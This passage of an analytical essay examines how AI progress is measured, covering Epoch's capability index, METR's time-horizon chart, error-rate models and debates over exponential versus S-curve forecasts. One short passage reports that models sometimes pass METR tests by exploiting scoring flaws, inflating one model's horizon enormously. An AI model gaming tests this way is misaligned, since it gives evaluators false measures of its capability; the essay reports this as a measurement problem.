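| 0 | 120 | 12% | 0.5% | 1 |
| 1 | 135 | 30% | 10% | 8 |
| 2 | 150 | 59% | 72% | 64 |
| 3 | 165 | 83% | 98% | 512 |

Every column shows the same progress. The index rises in a straight line, ARC-AGI scores go from very low to very high in three years, WeirdML scores climb at an almost even pace, and the time horizon grows exponentially. Someone who watched only ARC-AGI would report a sudden leap in the second year. A model needs only 13 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, against 35 on WeirdML. At 15 points a year, that takes ten months on ARC-AGI and more than two years on WeirdML.

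A commenter on Lewis's essay argued that linear progress on the ECI is exponential improvement, because the index can be read as odds, as with Elo, which would give it a ratio scale. When the index rises linearly, the odds of a correct answer do grow exponentially, but the rate depends on the benchmark's slope. Fifteen points multiply the odds by 23 on ARC-AGI and by 3.3 on WeirdML. Lewis adds that even if every benchmark had the same slope, the scale would only measure the odds of answering benchmark questions.

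### How far the straight line can be trusted

Epoch AI claims that the index measures how far apart models are, as well as ranking them. In theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. On the original paper's scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people had found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the scores of early models were unreliable because few benchmarks covered them, and that steady releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step seem less impressive. Lewis thinks a simpler explanation is that the intervals come from the modelling assumptions and need not match anybody's sense of progress.

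He doesn't think the choice of link matters much for the broad trend. He worries more that the index assumes a curve of the same shape for every benchmark, apart from a shift and a stretch. Developers design new benchmarks to separate the models of their day, so the tests change along with the capability they measure. If capability were levelling off while each new benchmark was only slightly harder but separated models more finely, scores would still rise quickly from one benchmark to the next. The statistical method can distinguish this from real progress only if the curves share one shape. Without that assumption, the data show only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

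Education researchers face the same problem when they combine tests for different school years into a single scale. Depending on the method, children's learning seems to speed up or slow down as they grow older, and little other evidence shows which is right. These researchers also have much better data than the ECI uses. An exam board may have thousands of pupils' answers to hundreds of questions, while the ECI treats each of its 41 benchmarks as one question, and most models have taken only a minority of them.

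A single number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test with images. If testers add more coding benchmarks, models that are good at coding will get higher overall scores. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an outside attempt to refit Epoch's index with more benchmarks and with human test-takers, gives noticeably different values.

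The straight line is good evidence that models have improved across many tests without an obvious pause, but poor evidence that they progressed by an equal amount each year. Whether yearly gains count as equal depends on the choice of link function, which the data barely constrain.

### One picture on two axes

METR's time horizon looks like the natural remedy. It is measured in minutes of human work, which have a true zero, and it has grown exponentially. Lewis argues that this exponential and the straight line of the ECI are the same picture with different axes. METR's statistical model, leaving aside the details of how it estimates horizons, has the form

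P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the AI system's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the ECI equation with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. METR converts log h back into minutes for publication.

Because METR gives every model the same set of tasks, the share of tasks a model completes (its raw score) almost determines its time horizon. Lewis plotted one against the other and found that the horizon roughly doubles with every 6 percentage points of raw score. A model that goes from 40 to 70 per cent of the tasks gains five doublings, which makes its horizon about 32 times as long. A chart of raw scores over time contains the same information as a chart of horizons, but the raw score rises in a straight line, which has been steeper since 2024, while the horizon rises exponentially.

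Lewis compares two of Anthropic's models to show what follows from taking the minutes literally. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719, a difference of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which amounts to 293 minutes. On the other axis, the upgrade is 1.3 doublings, or roughly 8 percentage points of raw score.

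Lewis concedes that the example is a little unfair. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, measurements in that range are very uncertain, and on the 80 per cent horizon the same upgrade is only 40 per cent as large as all earlier progress. But any exponential shows the same pattern. Growth over the latest doubling time equals all the growth before it, so an upgrade that spans slightly more than one doubling time exceeds all earlier progress.

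The example has a weakness as an argument. When a company's sales more than double in a year, the increase is also larger than the previous year's total, and nobody finds that absurd. The result seems strange for AI only because people already feel that capability does not work like sales. Lewis does offer a reason to share that feeling. In studies of human test-takers, the time people need grows roughly exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty and their own ability. A child may take minutes over a multiplication that an adult does in a second, yet few would call the adult hundreds of times more capable. If human time behaves like this, a model whose ability rises steadily will show an exponential time horizon because of how the time people need increases with difficulty.

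The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR found that its own software engineers completed tasks from its codebase about ten times as fast as the outsiders it hired to measure how long the tasks take. A faster reference group would shorten every time horizon by a similar factor. On a logarithmic chart, the line would move down but keep its slope, so the doubling time is more reliable than any claim that a model can do "a day's work".

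### Hours and money

The best reply to Lewis is that hours of human work are a meaningful unit in themselves. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a task that takes a person two hours costs about twice as much as one that takes an hour. Someone who wants to know how large a piece of work a machine can take over has good reason to want the answer in hours and no use for its logarithm. Lewis accepts that this is a sensible way to read the measure but doubts that it is very useful, because longer horizons have not translated neatly into output. While the horizon of leading models grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20 per cent loss to a 20 per cent gain, with many caveats.

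It is meaningful to say that the length of task AI systems can complete has grown exponentially, and on METR's tasks it is correct. A forecaster can use that trend to estimate when the length will reach a month. But it doesn't follow that AI becomes twice as capable every few months. That claim needs a ratio scale of capability, and no one has built one. Claims that progress is merely linear because the ECI rises in a straight line fail for the same reason. Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed between their fixed points, and physicists needed a theory of heat to settle the matter. There is no comparable theory of AI capability yet.

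If hours are a useful measure because they have economic meaning, money is a more direct one. Revenue has a true zero and can double in the ordinary sense, which is why Lewis considers economic measures the least bad. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. In September 2026, Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* cited unnamed sources who put the figure at nearly $70 billion. If that is right, revenue has more than tripled in each of two successive periods of a year or less.

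However, revenue measures what customers pay, which depends only partly on capability. Sales can grow for years after models stop improving, as more firms adopt them. They can also stagnate while models improve, if competition forces prices down. The price of a given benchmark score has been falling several-fold a year. Revenue also leaves out whatever customers would have paid above the price, and harm to people who are not customers. Lewis notes that AI companies' revenue and capital spending are growing roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is still hard to make out.

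Revenue also can't grow without limit. One commenter on the essay calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal the output of the rest of the world economy in about three years.

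## The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

METR's chart of time horizons is the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially. The journalist Lee (2026) calls it "the most famous chart in AI" in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Whether or not hours of human work are a good measure of capability, anyone who extrapolates from the chart needs to know how METR obtains the points and how closely its tasks resemble real work.

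### From timed people to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks from three collections for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The first collection has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. The second has 97 tasks in programming, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, which take from one minute to 30 hours. The third has seven research-engineering problems that take eight hours each. A program scores every task.

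METR then timed skilled people with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that gives less weight to a few very slow ones. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no timed attempt.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it write and run commands on a computer. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted this curve to each model's results:

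p = σ(β(log h − log t))

This is the logistic curve that Lewis compared with the ECI, where p is the probability of success and t the time a person needs. The fitting procedure finds the slope β and the 50 per cent horizon h that best match the results. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, which is easier to see in the odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Suppose h is one hour and β is 1. The model's odds of success on a 15-minute task are then 4 to 1, an 80 per cent chance, so its 80 per cent horizon is 15 minutes. Its odds on a four-hour task are 1 to 4.

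Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to log h against release date for 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. The line explained at least 96 per cent of the variation in log h. This close fit does not rule out the S-curve that Ge and colleagues later fitted to METR's data.

The choice of tasks, like the choice of people, shifts every model's horizon together, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the line more than its height. The slope also matters more for forecasts. Their example starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1. If that horizon were half as long, AI would become able to complete month-long tasks 0.6 years later, while a doubling time twice as long would cause a delay of 4.8 years.

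### The series since 2019

In the table below, the figure for GPT-2 comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the next four come from Lee's rounded list. The last comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models. The right-hand column gives the doubling time implied by each model and the one above it.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Implied doubling time |
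|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 7.1 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | unknown |

Growth seems to have sped up. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. METR estimated that horizons on this suite had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

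A doubling time based on only two models can be badly wrong, though. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein, a member of METR's staff, called the measurement "extremely noisy." If GPT-5's horizon is taken to be exactly three hours, the doubling time would be eight months at the lower end of the interval and about six weeks at the upper end. The interval is so wide because METR can estimate a horizon precisely only if the model fails enough of the hard tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones.

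As models fail fewer tasks, the results also depend more on METR's method of analysis. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected earlier models less.

Cheating can change the estimates far more, because models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rather than by doing the task. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored such attempts. The longest task in the original suite took 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours mostly reflects the shape of the fitted curve. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

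### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a new suite, TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. This is somewhat slower than the 89-day doubling time METR found in January, but the tasks are different. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original.

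Errors in the estimated lengths of very long tasks can distort the trend. METR saw a similar distortion when Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems whose makers had estimated how long each would take. Problems in the easiest group, estimated at under 15 minutes, took METR's own testers 33 minutes on average. Weak models mostly solve easy problems, so the low estimates made these models' horizons too short and later growth too steep. The resulting doubling time was about 70 days, half the 143 days that METR's own tasks gave for models from 2024.

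The update also covers work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this weakness to reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer quickly, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show.

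These tasks matter because they are part of AI research, which AI may already be speeding up at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that possibility. But a score of zero gives no growth rate, because models may be getting better at designing evaluations without yet reaching the standard that METR's staff would call useful. Later models will have to take the same test to establish a trend.

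### Half-lives and the price of reliability

The logistic curve describes METR's results without explaining why longer tasks are harder or why horizons should grow exponentially. Toby Ord suggests a mechanism in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that one uncorrected mistake ruins a task, and that the chance of making one is the same for every minute of human work the task contains. The success rate then decays like a radioactive sample:

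p = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is again the 50 per cent horizon. A model with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks, 6 per cent of four-hour tasks and 0.4 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

For 99 per cent reliability, log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145, so the horizon is one sixty-ninth of the half-life. The one-hour model can then handle tasks of only 52 seconds, and Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, can handle tasks of about ten minutes. To complete 12-hour tasks 99 per cent of the time, a model would need a half-life 69 times as long as Opus 4.6's, which is just over six doublings. An employer who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred should therefore expect to wait 22 months longer than the headline figure implies if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about three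 and a half years longer if it doubles every seven.

The same reasoning connects errors with exponential growth. Let q be the chance of a fatal mistake at each step. The chance of getting through n steps is (1 − q)^n, which equals one half when

n = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − q)) ≈ 0.693 / q

The number of steps a model can manage is therefore inversely proportional to its error rate. If developers halve the error rate every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months. Raising the success rate of each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes the manageable task ten times as long, from 69 steps to 693. Raising it to 99.99 per cent makes the task about ten times longer again.

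A model can also lower q by catching its mistakes before they do harm. Kwa and colleagues read failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32.

Ord's formula is too simple to match all the data. It implies that the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50 per cent horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon as 27 minutes, a nearly elevenfold gap. Models fail at short tasks and succeed at long ones more often than a constant error rate predicts.

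Differences between tasks could produce this pattern. Suppose a model has a half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks, because they involve something it does badly, and ten hours on the rest. Ord's formula holds exactly for each kind of task, but the model's overall 50 per cent horizon is about 43 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon about 7 minutes, a sixfold gap. The model is unreliable on short tasks because some of them involve its weakness, and its developers could gain more by fixing that weakness than by reducing errors everywhere.

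The choice of curve hardly affects the 50 per cent horizon but makes a large difference at high reliability. Ord's formula gives Opus 4.5 a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes, while a logistic curve drawn through its 50 and 80 per cent horizons gives about seven seconds. Nobody can yet say which is closer to the true figure, because measuring such high success rates requires a very large set of tasks scored almost without error. Kwa and colleagues did not think they could measure even a 95 per cent horizon with confidence.

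Requiring an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50 per cent shortened the horizons but did not slow their growth. In the data up to early 2025, the 80 per cent horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50 per cent horizon every 207 days.

### Whose hours?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. One of his complaints is that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR did indeed have little data on each task. In the two collections of longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, an average of fewer than three successes per task.

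METR ignored the time people spent on failed attempts. On the longest tasks, often more than half of the attempts failed, so the recorded times come only from people who happened to succeed and are probably too short. Kwa and colleagues conclude that they may be underestimating both the length of these tasks and the pace of progress.

When METR calculated a time horizon for human professionals by the method it uses for models, the result was about an hour and a half, even though it had paid them to work for up to eight hours. Read literally, this would make Opus 4.6, with its horizon of about 12 hours, eight times as good as the professionals. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low, partly because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early on a hard task and move to one where they could earn more. Still, a 12-hour horizon does not show that a model performs as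 well as a professional given 12 hours.

The testers were also new to every task, while employees usually know the systems they work on. On jobs from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. One job was to add simple comments to ten files. The maintainers needed less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, while AI models failed in all 30 attempts. Overall, the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict and much worse than the maintainers' times would. If the 5- to 18-fold gap held generally, a "12-hour" task would take an experienced employee between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

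*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data, finds that the time a task takes humans still predicts quite well how hard it is for AI, though the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Time spent reading instructions may be part of the cause. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

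### From test tasks to real work

Real jobs rarely come with a complete description and an automatic score. To measure the effect of this, Kwa and colleagues gave each of the longer tasks a "messiness" score from 0 to 16, with one point for each feature such as a changing environment, a limited resource or a mistake that cannot be undone. Among tasks of equal length, the success rate fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness. But models improved as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. On tasks of under an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

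This is good evidence that moderate messiness does not slow the trend. However, the average task scored only 3.2 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the work people mean by automating research.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more open-ended problem that METR has since tried. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 improved on it by about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two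 older models turned out to be random noise.

METR used these results to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. The estimates ranged from zero to $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work, which is not far from the longest horizons on its ordinary tests. The human costs are very uncertain because METR based them on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimates.

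The most direct evidence comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Success also varied greatly with the type of work, so a single time horizon for "AI research" averages over large differences. Agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they completed 69 per cent of communication tasks and 43 per cent of work on research infrastructure.

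In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared such workplace data with the benchmark trend. He found that agents reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. He then used the ECI to estimate the same systems' 80 per cent horizons on METR's scale, and got roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times the workplace figures.

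Part of this gap may arise because the workplace and benchmark figures measure task length in different people's hours. If the workplace figures refer to employees who know the code, the difference METR found between contractors and maintainers would account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a twofold to eightfold gap. Messier work could plausibly explain the rest. The benchmark estimate is also uncertain because it relies on converting one index into another.

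If both horizons grow equally fast, even a 33-fold gap amounts to only five doublings, or 18 months at the latest rate. Naam's more serious claim is that they grow at different rates. He found that between June and October, OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied.

Judging by OpenAI's published success rates, the answer seems to depend on the level of reliability. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the two pairs of figures above, and treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The doubling time is therefore about five months, not much longer than on METR's tests. On the same curves, the 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80 per cent values lie far outside the range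 of the data. But they fit Naam's finding that agents have become much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones.

The tasks may also have become harder over those seven months, since researchers who see agents improve are likely to give them harder work. That would hold the success rate down even if the agents were getting better quickly. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but they are tasks that nobody needed done.

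## The case that progress is levelling off

Some researchers think METR's own measurements show that the fastest growth is over. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. If they are right, horizons have gained fewer minutes each month since then and are approaching a ceiling. The version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has a firmer title than the original: *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In the abstract, they deny that the data support exponential growth even in the short term. However, their stated goal is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they do not claim to have a rigorous forecast of their own.

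### A closer fit, measured in minutes

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by averaging the squared gaps, in minutes, between each model's measured horizon and the curve. The average was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes, so the logistic curve looks far better.

However, squaring errors measured in minutes gives the latest models almost all the weight. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, had a horizon of 173 minutes, while an early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes. If a curve misses both by 10 per cent, the squared error is about 300 for the newer model and 0.3 for the older one. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10 per cent miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues concede that it is unfair to compare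 curves fitted in these different ways.

The difference in scores is also small compared with the measurement error. METR (2026) puts its error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 95 per cent interval ran from 81 to 411 minutes. A curve that matched the other 14 models perfectly and missed this one by 71 minutes would score 340 but still pass well inside the interval.

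Both scores also measure how well the curves fit the data the researchers used to draw them. A logistic curve has an extra adjustable number, its ceiling, so it can never fit that data worse than an exponential if both are fitted by the same criterion. METR gives a related reason for not using a logistic curve, that small differences in early data lead to wildly different ceilings. It also argues that it has seen no sign of slowing, but whether progress is slowing is the point in dispute.

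### Multiplying S-curves

In Ge and colleagues' second model, overall capability is the product of two parts, each of which follows its own S-curve. The first is the base capability that a language model gains from ordinary training, and the second is the capability it gains from learning to reason at length before answering. If base capability doubles and reasoning capability triples, overall capability grows sixfold.

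The fitted base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The reasoning curve has its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning drove most of the recent gains, and its contribution was due to start slowing in the middle of 2026.

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about why such a product can look exponential for a long time. Suppose AI depends on three techniques, each contributing a factor that doubles every year until it nears its ceiling, the first in year 10, the second in year 20 and the third in year 30. For the first ten years all three factors are doubling, so their product grows 8-fold a year. It then grows 4-fold a year until year 20 and 2-fold a year until year 30, when it levels off. Each of these stretches is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Someone with data only from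 years 21 to 28 would see exponential growth and no sign that it was about to end. The theorem covers any number of identical S-curves spaced evenly and far enough apart.

This is a good reason not to treat a long exponential as proof that no limit is near. But growth in the example slows at every bend, which fits METR's data badly. On a logarithmic scale a logistic curve only ever flattens, so the growth rate of a product of such curves can never rise, whereas METR's horizons have doubled faster since 2024. To produce a speed-up, a new factor has to start at 1, where it has no effect, and then begin to rise. Reasoning can be described naturally this way, since developers hardly trained for it before 2024. Another new technique could speed growth up again in the same way.

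Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model levels off because it includes no further breakthroughs, and they leave it to people who know the research to judge whether one as large as reasoning is coming. They also say that their decision to multiply the two abilities is critical to the result and needs much more testing. One candidate for the next breakthrough is continual learning, in which models keep learning after their training ends. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip mentions that some industry insiders have hinted at progress on it, which is weak evidence.

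### What later models did

The logistic fit can be checked against models that Ge and colleagues did not use. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. A logistic curve that passes near both is at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in June. The inflection point of a logistic curve is at half its ceiling, so the ceiling must be a little over three hours.

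Three of Anthropic's models have since exceeded that. The figures below come from METR, Lee and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Task suite | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original, 170 tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | enlarged, 228 tasks | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | enlarged, 228 tasks | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

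Only Opus 4.5 allows a like-for-like comparison, because METR measured it on the original suite. METR published the result on 19 December 2025, before the paper appeared, but the paper's data end in November. The estimate is well above the implied ceiling, though its uncertainty interval includes that ceiling.

METR tested the other two models on the enlarged suite, which tends to give recent models longer horizons. The change lengthened Opus 4.5's horizon by 11 per cent and GPT-5's by 55 per cent, the largest rise. Raising the 200-minute ceiling by 55 per cent gives 5.2 hours. The lower bound of the interval for Opus 4.6 is just below that, but the lower bound for Mythos Preview is more than three hours above it.

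These intervals leave out some of the uncertainty. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, relying on estimates for the rest. Even so, the horizons would have to be too high by a factor of about three to fit under the adjusted ceiling. The S-curve that bent in June 2025 has therefore failed as a forecast, though one with a later bend and a higher ceiling could still be right.

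Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* makes an early bend look even less likely. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models covered most of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024. Each doubling since then has required them to solve distinctly harder problems, yet the doublings have not slowed down. Unlike Ge and colleagues, Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves against results they had held back from the fitting. But they did not try to predict how later models would perform and took no position on whether the exponential would continue.

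Ge and colleagues' second model has not been ruled out. It stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then flattens, so the data in the table can't test it. Results since then are evidence against it, but they are not decisive. Kinniment and colleagues reported a 3.6-month doubling time in November, and Epoch AI's index has risen steadily. Neither shows a slowdown, but a trend line fitted to several years of data would hardly move if growth had slowed only in the last few months.

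Models released in early 2027 will provide a clearer test. An S-curve has only one doubling left at its inflection point, and the base curve had almost no growth left by June 2026, so the second model allows little more than one doubling after that date. At METR's latest rate, horizons would quadruple by mid-January 2027. If models released early that year have horizons four times as long as those of June 2026, the second model will have failed too.

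### Calling the bend too early

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues, whom he calls the Wharton team, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). A sigmoid is an S-curve. Alexander accepts that every exponential must end and gives the air speed record as an example. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved up to a limit, and the record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine. But he objects that people assume growth will start to slow at the moment they happen to be looking.

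He gives two earlier examples. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that the decline was about to slow. Energy forecasters repeatedly expected solar installations to level off, but installations kept growing at the same rate. Birth rates must flatten eventually, and South Korea's may have done so in 2025, but a forecaster who predicts this every year deserves no credit when it finally happens.

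Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they are weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail. Someone else could as easily collect exponentials that people extended too far, such as air speed. The examples do support the narrower point that people can know a limit exists without knowing when growth will reach it.

Alexander thinks the best way to find that date is to understand the process behind the trend. For AI, forecasters can model the supply of chips, power and money, and he reports that those who have tried expect the current pace to last a few more years. For anyone who distrusts such models, he proposes Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

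The rule follows from a short argument. Suppose a trend has lasted T years and will end at some unknown date. If an observer arrives at a random moment in its life, the fraction of that life already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next t years only if that fraction is greater than T/(T + t), and the probability of this is

P = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

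Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is 7. The chance the trend ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2) = 2/9, or 22 per cent. The chance it ends within seven more years is 7/14, or half, so its median remaining life is seven years. Alexander also calls this the average, but the formula gives an infinite average because a small share of trends last enormously long.

The calculation assumes that the observer knows the trend's age and nothing else, and both assumptions are questionable. Alexander's rule predicts the time until a trend "changes shape", which could mean speeding up as well as slowing down. If METR's horizons changed shape in 2024, when they began to double faster, the present trend is two years old and has a 50 per cent chance of ending within two more years. Counting from Moore's observation about chips in 1965 gives 3 per cent, and the rule provides no basis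 for choosing between these dates.

Observers don't arrive at random moments in a trend either. People started arguing about the future of AI because its progress had become spectacular, and nobody knows whether trends tend to reach that point early or late. Observers also know a good deal about the supply of chips and electricity, and that evidence should move their estimate away from the one the rule gives.

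Lindy's law is therefore most useful as a check on confidence. It gives a 22 per cent chance that the trend will break within two years and a 42 per cent chance that it will break within five. Anyone who is sure that AI progress will stall within two years, or that the trend will continue to 2031, needs a reason to depart so far from these figures.

### The record of exponential forecasts for technology

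*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) offers a fairer test than a few chosen examples, using yearly cost and production figures for 62 other technologies, from transistors to beer. It tries six formulas by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. The formulas include a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of the total number of units ever produced.

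Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Their forecasts were similar because production usually grew exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−at) and total production grows as e^(gt), then cost also falls as production to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws would give different forecasts if production stopped growing, but that rarely happened in the data. It could happen in AI if a shortage of chips or power held back training compute. Progress would then slow under Wright's law but continue under Moore's law.

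The worst formula in the contest, William Nordhaus's combination of Moore's and Wright's laws, matched past costs well, but its forecasts had such large and erratic errors that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Another formula with an extra parameter also did worse over long periods. An extra parameter does not always make forecasts worse, but it makes a close fit to past data less impressive, and the same caution applies to elaborate curves fitted to METR's data.

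Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly the errors of a simple exponential forecast should grow. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks stay in the series instead of fading away. To forecast, they extended the average change of the last m years by another τ years. The expected squared error is then

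E = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the size of a typical yearly shock on the logarithmic scale. The term τ comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the growth rate, a mistake that repeats every year. The two terms are equal when τ = m, meaning that forecasters look as far ahead as their data go back. Further ahead, a wrong growth rate adds more error than new shocks do.

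The table uses the formula to show the factor by which a forecast typically misses when the forecaster has seven years of data, about the length of METR's series. The columns use the shock sizes that Farmer and Lafond measured for three technologies.

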